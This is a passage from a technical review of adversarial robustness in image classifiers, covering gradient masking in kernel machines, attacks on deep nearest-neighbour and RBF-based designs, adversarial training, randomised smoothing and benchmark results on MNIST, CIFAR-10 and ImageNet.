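At a perturbation size of 40/255, measuring the kernel classifier's accuracy with the gradient attack overestimated it by 63 points. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to random functions that oscillate so rapidly that the slope at a point is a poor guide to the direction in which the loss rises overall.

For exact kernel machines, SPSA was always weaker than the gradient attack, and Yadav and colleagues took this to mean that there was no masking. However, against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 3.9%, while SPSA reduced it only to 58.9%. SPSA therefore missed more than half of the images that an attacker could have changed successfully, so it was too weak to reveal moderate masking.

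SPSA is weak here because it uses only sixteen random directions in a 784-dimensional space, so its estimate has an expected correlation of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. If a narrow kernel's gradient points away from the nearest boundary, SPSA estimates the same unhelpful direction with added noise. SPSA also changes each pixel by at most 0.001 when it estimates the slope, so if the scores are nearly flat, the difference between the two losses may round to zero even where an exact gradient would still have a usable sign.

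The SPSA tables for ordinary Gaussian kernel logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the machine scored 73.4%. The tables do include an adversarially trained version for KMNIST, and SPSA was weaker there too. These checks make rapidly oscillating gradients unlikely, but they cannot rule out the possibility that an attack followed a smooth gradient in the wrong direction.

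The two-example problem shows that smoothly varying scores do not guarantee that a kernel machine is easy to attack with gradients, although Yadav and colleagues suggest that they should make it an easy target. The accuracy of some machines also levels off at large budgets, which can be a sign of failed attacks. On FashionMNIST, Laplace logistic regression fell only from 33.8% to 26.0% as the budget rose from 32/255 to 55/255, while the Laplace SVM fell from 12.7% to 0.3%.

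### A test that would decide

To find out whether narrow kernels are really more robust, researchers need an attack that knows where the rival classes are. The bandwidth should not affect its ability to find them. For a kernel machine this information is available, because the training examples show where each class lies. A suitable test of the KMNIST result could run as follows:

1. Train Gaussian kernel logistic regression at several bandwidths and record the clean accuracy of each machine.
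2. For each test image, take stored images of other classes and move every pixel as far towards each of them as the budget allows. Check whether any of the resulting images changes the label.
3. Starting from any successes, search along the boundary for smaller changes, using only the predicted labels.
4. Where no such starting point exists, follow the gradient of the difference between the logarithms of positive scores, in high-precision arithmetic. Where scores are negative, use Biggio and colleagues' term that pulls the input towards examples of the rival class.
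5. Build adversarial images against a machine with a wide kernel and try them on the narrow ones.
6. Count an image as robust only if it survives all of these attacks and the original one.

The second step needs no gradient and covers cases where an ordinary attack moves into a region without data. The fifth step uses the informative gradients of a wide-kernel classifier to find boundaries that the narrow-kernel classifier may share. The final count would still only be an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

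If the 73.4% holds under a stronger attack and the machines with narrower kernels keep their lead, then the bandwidth and the loss do move the boundary away from the data. If it falls towards the 12.5% of Gaussian ridge regression, most of the advantage came from the weakness of the original attack. An intermediate result is also plausible, since narrowing a kernel can both improve the boundary and make the boundary harder for an attack to find.

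## Does comparison in a learned feature space keep the robustness?

Most of the kernel machines in these tests compared raw pixels, which makes them inaccurate on photographs. One compromise is to have a deep network turn each input into features and then classify by similarity between those features. Bengio and LeCun got high accuracy on cluttered photographs of toys this way. The robustness of this combination depends on how much the features change when an attacker changes the pixels.

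### A safe radius among features and at the input

Let φ be the feature map, the part of the network that turns an input x into features φ(x). If its Lipschitz constant is L, then

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Suppose the similarity rule keeps its label as long as the features move by less than R, and the feature map stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Moving the input by t then moves the features by at most Lt, so the label cannot change if t is below R/L. With R = 2 and L = 50, that guaranteed radius is 0.04. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it is about a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. An L of 50 is not extreme, since ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 can together stretch them by a factor of up to 58.

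R/L is a lower bound on the true radius, and the two can be equal. For example, a feature map might leave the first of two measurements alone and multiply the second by 50. If two stored examples of different classes agree in the first measurement and differ by 0.08 in the second, their features lie 4 apart. The feature rule is then safe up to R = 2 at each example, and changing the second measurement by R/L = 2/50 = 0.04 reaches the boundary. Training can favour such a map whenever a faint signal predicts the label well, as the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied do.

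Wide gaps between classes in feature space are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the features by ten makes both R and L ten times larger but changes no labels.

Learned features also cannot improve on the raw-pixel guarantee at the stored examples. If a stored example lies at pixel distance d from the nearest stored example of another class, their features are at most Ld apart. A nearest-neighbour rule on the features then has R of at most Ld/2 at that example, so R/L is at most d/2, which the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels already guarantees. Learned features can improve the guarantee only for new inputs, such as the 7 that moved sideways and ended up closer in pixels to a stored 1.

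### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed comparing the input with training examples at every layer of a trained network instead of only at the end. The method works as follows:

1. Pass the training examples through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. For a new input, find the k training examples whose outputs are closest to its own at each layer.
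3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. Choose the label with the fewest.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a set of held-out examples. The share of held-out examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours is the input's credibility.

An altered photograph of a panda may have pandas as neighbours in the early layers and school buses in the later ones, and this disagreement results in low credibility. In terms of the bound, the change has passed through fewer layers that could stretch it when it reaches an early layer, so an attacker who needs neighbours of the wrong class at every layer should have to change the pixels more.

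Papernot and McDaniel found credibility below 10% on inputs from classes missing from the training data and on rotated or otherwise transformed inputs, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. Adversarial examples made with existing attacks also had low credibility. When Papernot and McDaniel adapted the attack to the method, it often had to alter what the image showed before the prediction changed.

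### Nearest neighbours under stronger attacks

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) tested a simpler version that searches for neighbours at a single layer. On MNIST, replacing the last layer of a conventional network with a vote among 75 neighbours raised the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the classifier from 1.47 to 2.11. For a network trained on blends of pairs of images, the average rose from 0.61 to 2.07.

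The choice of features made a large difference. Features trained to pull each class into a tight cluster gave the highest clean accuracy, 99.4%, but the lowest robustness, since an average change of 1.71 was enough to fool the classifier. Sitawarin and Wagner suggested that learning such clusters may make the network especially sensitive, which would mean a larger L. A vote among neighbours in raw pixels was only 94.6% accurate, but fooling it took an average change of 3.14. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images without labels, gave results close to those for pixels, with 95.1% accuracy and an average change of 3.07.

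These averages depend on the attack, and the vote is hard to attack because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner used a gradient attack that replaces the vote with a smooth approximation. One adversarially trained model appeared very robust under this attack, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled it with changes averaging about 2.0. They attributed the difference to gradient masking. On two other models they checked, the gradient attack did about as well as the label-only one or better.

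Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, then built a better attack and used it against their own defence, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, and a design by Dubey and colleagues that combines features from several layers. They tested each classifier on 100 MNIST digits that it had labelled correctly. The table gives the average ℓ2 change that fooled each one. For the two plain networks, this average comes from a standard attack that searches for the smallest successful change.

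| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 98.8% | – | 1.40 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on its features | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Single-layer neighbours on its features | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues' design on its features | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Five nearest neighbours on pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | 2.83 |
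| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on its features | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer neighbours on its features | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' design on its features | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Under the earlier attack, single-layer neighbours seemed to add 0.70 to the conventional network's robustness. Under the stronger attack they added 0.12, and Dubey and colleagues' design did worse than the network alone. The earlier attack identified the relevant neighbours only at the start, so its selection became outdated as the input changed. Its search could also get stuck, because the network makes the search space uneven.

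In all three designs, comparing pixels gave more robustness than comparing features from a conventional network, but clean accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower. One would expect this if the feature map amplifies small changes and the later comparison cannot undo this.

Features from the adversarially trained network were better, but none of the three designs was as robust as that network with its ordinary last layer. All three designs were more accurate on clean digits, and single-layer neighbours gained over 2 points. Adding the neighbours therefore seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

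Even the stronger attack overestimates robustness somewhat. For a single nearest neighbour on pixels, an exact method can find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Sitawarin and Wagner compared the two on 3s and 5s, and the average change was 2.48 with the exact method and 2.75 with their attack, about 11% more. No exact method is available for the designs with learned features. The tests also covered only MNIST, so Sitawarin and Wagner did not conclude that Dubey and colleagues' design must fail on the much larger photographs it was intended for.

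The credibility score was harder to manipulate than the label. In this test, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors used 75 neighbours at each of four layers, 300 in all. Making about 98% of them belong to the wrong class took an average change of 3.39, nearly twice the 1.75 that flipped the label. The resulting credibility was still only 0.275, because most clean digits have even fewer disagreeing neighbours. Making all 300 agree took a change of 4.03. Changes of this size are clearly visible and contain parts of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner considered credibility promising for filtering out attacks on MNIST, but warned that an attack better designed to evade such a filter might overturn the result.

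### Deep networks with a distance-based output

A network can also learn its templates together with its features. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* gives each class k a distance

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀφ(x) + b_k‖

raised to a power that depends on the norm. Training adjusts the matrix A_k, the vector b_k and the feature map φ. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold T. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used a distance-based last layer in their digit recogniser LeNet-5 in the 1990s, but later networks replaced it with a linear layer that was easier to train.

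*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* makes training easier with a loss that adds the distance to the correct class and a penalty for every wrong class closer than a margin λ:

d_y(x) + Σ max(0, λ − d_j(x))

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the others. The second part also prevents the network from mapping every image to the same point, which would make all the distances zero. With the best settings, clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.2%, slightly above the 99.1% of a similar convolutional network with a linear last layer.

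The robustness tests used 100 digits. For each digit, the attacks tried to reach each of the nine wrong labels, and the table shows how many they reached on average.

| Network | Single-step attack | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Deep RBF, threshold set for 98% clean accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Same, trained with random noise | 0.48 | 0.76 |
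| Same, with noise and a threshold set for 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Without noise in training, the repeated attack produced almost four times as many wrong labels on the deep RBF network as on the ordinary one, although it needed input changes about 3.5 times as large. Training with noise and using a stricter threshold brought the number of wrong labels close to zero.

The ordinary network's result casts doubt on the whole comparison. The network had no defence, yet the repeated attack reached only about one wrong label in nine, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had found a small change leading to a chosen wrong label for nearly every image they tried. The attacks ran at their default settings and evidently missed most of the successful changes to the ordinary network, so they may have missed many on the deep RBF network too.

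The robustness of a rejection rule also depends on the feature map. If an attacker can move the features to within the threshold distance T of the wrong template, the network accepts the input with full confidence. A threshold shrinks the region the attacker has to reach, but does not limit how far a small change in pixels can move the features.

### Distance units between the layers

In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues put Gaussian units inside a convolutional network. At each position in the image, these units compare the layer's features with learned centres, using a learned distance similar in form to the one in a Recursive Feature Machine. The network then passes on the units' outputs together with the original features.

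Keeping the original features helps training and accuracy, since the network can use them wherever the Gaussian units respond weakly. But it also lets an attacker bypass the Gaussian units. Even if the outputs of these units hardly change, a small perturbation can still grow from layer to layer through the original features, which contribute directly to the final score.

The reported results are nevertheless strong. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the most effective attack left 64.3% accuracy, compared with under 1% for the same network without the Gaussian units. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the units, at 99.4%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, the query-only attack that Yadav and colleagues also used. SPSA left 70.9% accuracy, so it did no better than the gradient attack.

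That check is weaker than it seems, because SPSA left 32% accuracy on the undefended network, where a gradient attack left less than 1%. The Carlini–Wagner result is a clearer sign of trouble. This attack searches for the smallest successful change, normally without a size limit, so given enough time it should fool almost any classifier. After 50 steps, however, the defended network's accuracy was still 98.8%. The other attack had already fooled the network on more than a third of the digits, so the Carlini–Wagner search had missed changes that would have worked.

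They also tested the networks on telling healthy patients from those with a disease in chest X-rays. Two five-step attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, and the modified network's from 74% on clean images to 63% and 65%. Of the 200 test images, 107 were healthy, so always answering "healthy" would have scored 53.5%. Under these brief attacks, the modified network still scored about 10 points higher than that.

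### RBFI units and how to train them

Luca de Alfaro's *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* builds every layer from distance units, leaving no linear route around them. An RBFI unit (the I stands for the infinity norm) returns

exp(−max (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

where the maximum is over the inputs i, w is the unit's centre, and uᵢ says how much input i matters. The response is high only if every important input is close to the centre. A second type of unit returns one minus this value, so the two types act rather like AND and OR gates.

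Only the input with the largest scaled difference affects the unit's output, so small changes to many inputs do not add up. The unit's maximum slope with respect to ℓ∞ change is about 0.86 times the largest uᵢ, however many inputs there are. If every uᵢ is 3, the maximum slope is 2.6. With 784 inputs, the slope of an otherwise identical unit using ℓ2 distance could reach 72.

These properties also make the units hard to train. Far from its centre, a unit's response is almost flat, so its gradient is close to zero. Near the centre, the maximum passes the gradient to only one input at a time. De Alfaro therefore trained the networks with false gradients. The true slope of the exponential has size e^(−z), where z is the squared scaled distance. He replaced it with 1/√(1 + z), which at z = 9 is 0.32 instead of 0.0001. He also shared the gradient of the maximum among all inputs whose values were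 close to the largest. On MNIST, this raised the clean accuracy of one network from 86.4% to 96.8%.

Other researchers have since trained distance units at a larger scale. In *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026) used networks with Gaussian units as the upper layers of a large image network while it learned features without labels. They found these networks competitive with ordinary ones. They studied the quality of the features, not resistance to attack.

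De Alfaro's networks appeared almost immune on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

| Type of unit | Clean accuracy | Single step | Ten steps | 100 steps, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ReLU) | 98.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| Sigmoid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.8% |
| RBFI | 97.0% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The attack in the last column should be the strongest, but it left the ordinary network at 67.4% accuracy, while a single-step attack had left it at 2%. De Alfaro explained that this attack uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so it concentrates on a few pixels. He also acknowledged that the two sign-based attacks are ineffective against RBFI networks, because the gradient near real digits is a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie. So none of the three attacks is known to be strong against RBFI networks.

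The same weakness affects his comparison with adversarial training. The ordinary network trained on examples from the last attack resisted that attack best but did badly against the sign-based ones. A network trained successfully for a budget of 0.3 should withstand the sign-based attacks too, so the training examples were probably too easy. A fairer test would use a stronger attack both to train the ordinary network and to evaluate the RBFI one. The false gradients used to train the RBFI network might help with its evaluation, since de Alfaro designed them to stay informative where the true ones vanish.

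The slope of a single unit is not enough to show whether a network is robust either. Combining the slopes over all layers gave de Alfaro's main RBFI network a sensitivity bound of about 44. Under this bound, a perturbation of 0.3 could change the output by up to 13. The output only ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound does not guarantee any robustness to perturbations of that size.

### From features to prototypes

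Krotov and Hopfield's *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2018) approaches the problem through a single number, n, that controls how an associative memory uses its stored patterns. The network measures how much the input overlaps with each pattern, raises each positive overlap to the power n, and adds the results. The patterns are learned, so they can represent parts of digits or whole digits.

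Suppose a class's score is the sum of its patterns' overlaps with the input, each raised to the power n. One pattern for the correct class has an overlap of 0.9, while ten patterns for a rival class each have an overlap of 0.6. With n = 2, the correct class scores 0.81 and the rival 3.6, because many partial matches outweigh one good match. With n = 20, the scores are 0.12 and 0.0004, so the correct class scores higher because of its one close match. Training with a small n therefore favours patterns that act as features, each contributing a little to many decisions, while a large n favours prototypes, which are patterns that resemble complete examples.

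Krotov and Hopfield found that adversarial digits built against models with a small n, which correspond to networks with ordinary ReLU units, did not fool models with a large n. They also built images exactly on the decision boundary. For models with a large n, these images looked ambiguous to people and contained parts of both digits, which suggests that an image must change meaningfully to cross the boundary.

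The failure of transferred attacks is weak evidence compared with the ambiguous boundary images, since the shallow RBF network of 2014 also resisted transferred examples much better than direct attacks. The boundary images are more encouraging, but an image that a search finds on the boundary may not be the one closest to the original digit. A large power also makes scores nearly flat wherever no pattern matches well, which can cause a gradient attack to miss adversarial images, just as a narrow Gaussian kernel can. When whole digits serve as prototypes, the classifier also has the trouble with shifted and cluttered images that Bengio and LeCun described.

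### Limits on the feature map

The bound R/L is a reason to control L directly. Two well-known methods do something close to this, but their purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Deep networks often map such inputs close to familiar ones, and both methods are designed to keep the two apart so that a distance-based last layer can distinguish them.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduces DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which scores each class with a Gaussian unit around a class centre in feature space. During training, DUQ penalises the network when the total response of these units changes too quickly or too slowly with the input. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SNGP (spectral-normalized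 neural Gaussian process), which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch their input. On top of the network, it adds an approximate Gaussian process, which also uses a Gaussian kernel.

SNGP relies on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. These factors multiply across layers, so with α = 0.5 and ten layers, the combined factor lies between 0.001 and 58. The lower bound ensures that different inputs keep different features, but because of the upper bound, a safe radius of 2 in feature space would guarantee a radius of only 2/58 ≈ 0.035 at the input.

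Limits this loose barely reduce clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues reported almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for SNGP as for an ordinary network, and slightly less for DUQ. DUQ's penalty only discourages steep slopes around the training data, so it does not impose a strict limit, and an attacker can look for steep slopes elsewhere.

A tight limit can provide a guarantee. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) combined a single nearest neighbour with a network whose Lipschitz constant is known. On MNIST, they certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.86. The label was guaranteed to stay the same under any change of length up to 0.5 for 80% of test digits, and up to 1 for 36%. The average radius is about 15 times the 0.058 that Hein and Andriushchenko certified for a Gaussian kernel classifier, although much of the difference may be due to their looser bound.

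A small L makes classification harder when images of different classes lie close together. If L is 1, two images 0.5 apart have features at most 0.5 apart, and the classifier must tell them apart across that small gap. As Sitawarin and Wagner put it, a network that is insensitive to small changes cannot express an abrupt change in its output. This matters little on MNIST. They cite a network by Qian and Wegman that kept a clean accuracy of 98.2%, although it was designed so that its outputs never change faster than its inputs. Accuracy can fall much more on CIFAR-10, where the gradient penalty that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 81%.

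### Comparing attributes instead of features

Another way to widen the safe radius is to compare short lists of recognisable attributes, since a few wrong attributes need not change the answer. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) starts from a classifier with two parts. A neural network estimates attributes of the image, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a model that can compute exact probabilities efficiently, then relates these attributes to the classes.

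The original version weighs every combination of attributes separately. If an attack makes the network report a red no-entry sign as blue, most of the weight goes to a combination that hardly ever occurs with that class, and the prediction may fail. The robust version groups combinations into neighbourhoods. Each class's neighbourhood contains its typical combinations and the rare ones that differ from a typical one in at most r attributes, so a blue no-entry sign still counts as a no-entry sign.

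If typical combinations of different classes differ in at least d attributes, the neighbourhoods do not overlap as long as r is at most (d − 1)/2, rounded down. This again follows from the triangle inequality, with distance counted in attributes. In one test by Chen and Zhao, each image contained five MNIST digits and the label was their sum. They allowed only combinations for which d = 5, so r was 2 and the right class could still be closest when two digits were misread.

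When an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 targeted one digit at a time, the original classifier's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust classifier's stayed above 80%. When the attack targeted two digits, the robust classifier was 37 points ahead of the best alternative. Its lead tended to shrink when more than two digits were targeted, as the theory predicts.

Chen and Zhao also varied the neighbourhood size r while keeping the trained network fixed. Clean accuracy stayed nearly perfect from r = 0 to r = 4. Robust accuracy peaked at r = 2 and fell on both sides, because small neighbourhoods tolerate too few errors and large ones overlap. At r = 5 every neighbourhood contains every combination, so the output no longer depends on the image, and clean and robust accuracy were both 29.9%. Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on how far the best possible robust version can depart from the true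 class probabilities, but on their four datasets the departure was negligible.

The method has the same weakness as the other hybrids. It guarantees that a few wrong attributes do no harm, but not that a small change in pixels will corrupt only a few. On traffic signs, attacking one attribute often corrupted others, because the network had learned to predict attributes from one another. All diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, for example, so a change that hid the shape could also alter the predicted colour. The robust version had little advantage in such cases until Chen and Zhao trained the network on adversarial examples, which reduced the spread of errors between attributes.

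The attacks also targeted the attributes, not the final label directly. An attacker who knows the neighbourhoods could look for the combination of errors that most easily moves an input into another class. The datasets made this difficult by excluding combinations that would have put classes close together, and real categories may not be so well spaced.

### Which designs survived

Under attacks designed specifically for deep nearest-neighbour classifiers, on MNIST with conventionally trained features, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors kept more than half of its apparent robustness advantage over the plain network. Single-layer neighbours kept little of theirs, and Dubey and colleagues' design kept none. With adversarially trained features, all three were less robust than the adversarially trained network. Only the certified combination of a nearest neighbour with a Lipschitz-limited network is secure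 against stronger attacks, and only for small perturbations on an easy dataset.

The original tests of deep RBF networks, Gaussian layers and RBFI units are too weak to show whether these designs work. There is better evidence that neural probabilistic circuits tolerate a few wrong attributes, but they still rely on the network to keep the errors few. No one has shown that the similarity rule in any of these designs makes up for a feature map whose output an attacker can easily change.

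## Choosing and building a robust classifier

Developers can settle much of the choice between a similarity-based classifier and a deep network by testing how well ordinary distance between inputs predicts the labels in their own data. If it predicts them well, a kernel machine may be enough. Otherwise, they need a network and have to make it robust by training it differently, adding noise to its inputs or combining it with another classifier.

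### When comparing raw inputs is enough

A plain kernel machine or nearest-neighbour classifier is a sound choice if inputs that lie close together nearly always share a label, new inputs usually fall close to stored ones, and clean accuracy is about as high as a network's. Developers can check this before they build anything complicated:

1. Set aside some labelled data and find the nearest stored example to each input. If the two labels often differ, distance does not track meaning.
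2. For each of these inputs, compute the radius that the nearest-neighbour rule guarantees, and compare it with the attacker's budget in the same norm. If the radius is larger for most inputs, the stored examples cover the input space well enough.
3. Train a small network on the same data and compare the clean accuracies.

FashionMNIST does fairly well on the third check. Yadav and colleagues trained a Laplace SVM on it that was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than their fully connected network, though convolutional networks did better. Photographs tend to fail the first check.

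In tabular data, the measured similarity between two rows depends on the units. If one column gives weight in grams and another gives height in metres, a difference of 50 grams outweighs any difference in height between two people. Rescaling every column to the same spread is a simple remedy. A Recursive Feature Machine learns the scales from the labels, but this can make the classifier easier to attack along some directions.

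### Training times on FashionMNIST

Kernel machines are also quick to train. Yadav and colleagues timed a single training run of each classifier on the ten classes of FashionMNIST, using one graphics processor:

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 30 s | – |
| Kernel logistic regression | 30 s | 86,000 s |
| Kernel SVM | 45 s | – |
| Recursive Feature Machine | 100 s | – |
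| LeNet | 240 s | 720 s |
| Fully connected network | 300 s | 900 s |

Kernel ridge regression trains 24 times as fast as an adversarially trained LeNet and has fewer settings to tune. Yadav and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for kernel ridge regression, which would take about 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. They searched 108 combinations for the fully connected network, which would take about nine hours.

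The speed advantage disappears if the kernel machine itself needs adversarial training. Kernel logistic regression then takes about 24 hours, roughly 120 times as long as LeNet. The penalty on slopes adds coefficients to the solution for how each similarity changes when the stored example moves. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels and ten classes, this raises the number of coefficients from 600,000 to about 48 million.

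Exact kernel methods also scale badly with the number of examples. Storing the 3.6 billion similarities between all pairs of 60,000 images takes about 14 gigabytes in single precision. For the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, it would take more than 6 terabytes. Random feature classifiers avoid storing these similarities and train in about a second, but the version for the Laplace kernel lost most of its apparent robustness under a query-only attack.

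### Adversarial training and TRADES

Where distance between raw inputs is a poor guide to class, developers can train a deep network to give nearby inputs the same label. The usual method for CIFAR-10 attacks each image in ten steps of 2/255, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 in total, before each update to the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

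Plain adversarial training looks only at the loss on the attacked image. TRADES, the variant that did well in the experiments of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, has separate terms for accuracy and consistency. For each training image it minimises

L(p(x), y) + β max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. L is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move under attack and is zero if they stay the same. The KL term does not involve the correct label, so it rewards a consistent answer whether or not the answer is right. The weight β sets how much consistency counts.

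Suppose two networks classify the same image in a two-class problem. Under attack, both give the correct class a probability of 0.6, but on the clean image network A gives it a higher probability than network B does.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class, clean | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of correct class, attacked | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss on clean image | 0.105 | 0.357 |
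| KL term | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| Total with β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Total with β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

Networks A and B have the same loss on the attacked image, so they would be equally good under plain adversarial training. The TRADES loss is lower for A when β is 1 and for B when β is 5.

A larger β does not always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied β while training a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% when β was 3 and was 70.7% when β was 6. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for WideResNets, so developers need to tune β for each type of network.

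### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) traces to Cohen and colleagues, does provide one for ℓ2 changes. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs a network on all of them and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

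R = τz(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Here τ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the network's boundary is flat. If that boundary lies at distance R from the input, a noisy copy of the input falls on the correct side with probability p exactly when R = τz(p). An attacker then has to move the input a distance R before half the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. For a boundary of any other shape with the same p, the attacker has to move the input at least as far.

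Suppose τ is 0.5 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

- If 80% of noisy copies get the label "cat", the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.
- If 99% do, it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The true p is unknown, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is still only 1.91. A large certified radius therefore needs heavy noise, which hides detail in the image and usually lowers accuracy on clean images, even if the network trains on noisy ones.

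The certificate is weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 1.16/√3,072 ≈ 0.021, or about 5/255, in every value. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the same radius covers changes of up to about 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness step.

Smoothing and Gaussian kernels both average over a neighbourhood. But smoothing averages the network's outputs around the input rather than stored examples, so it keeps the network's ability to generalise to unfamiliar positions and backgrounds.

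### What current networks achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained models with the best networks trained without regard to robustness. These are the most robust models in each category:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary network |
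|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best ordinary networks have higher clean accuracy than robust ones partly because they have different designs and often more training data. When Bunzel matched the designs as closely as possible, the clean accuracy of robust models was still lower, on average by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ budget) and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 matches are approximate.

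Progress on ImageNet has been fast. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record 38.6% robust accuracy at the same budget. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024 and omits the best result from Wu and colleagues. Their largest transformer reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2 points above the leader on clean images and almost as robust.

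More training images account for much of the improvement. Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model, which generates new images resembling those it was trained on. When trained only on the original photographs, their smaller transformer had 77% accuracy on clean images and 57% under a 40-step attack. With nine generated images for every original one, its clean accuracy rose to 94% and its accuracy under attack to 74%. A larger network and longer training also raised both accuracies. The earlier networks had therefore not reached the highest accuracy the data allow.

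Scale alone may not close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss that adds a constant to two terms, one that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and one that shrinks as the number of images grows. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times as many as their best model used to reach 74%. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, but improving training methods looks more practical than adding computation.

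In a small study, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the errors to the attack, which altered about a tenth of the images so much that they no longer fit their original label. The practical ceiling on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore probably closer to 90% than to 100%.

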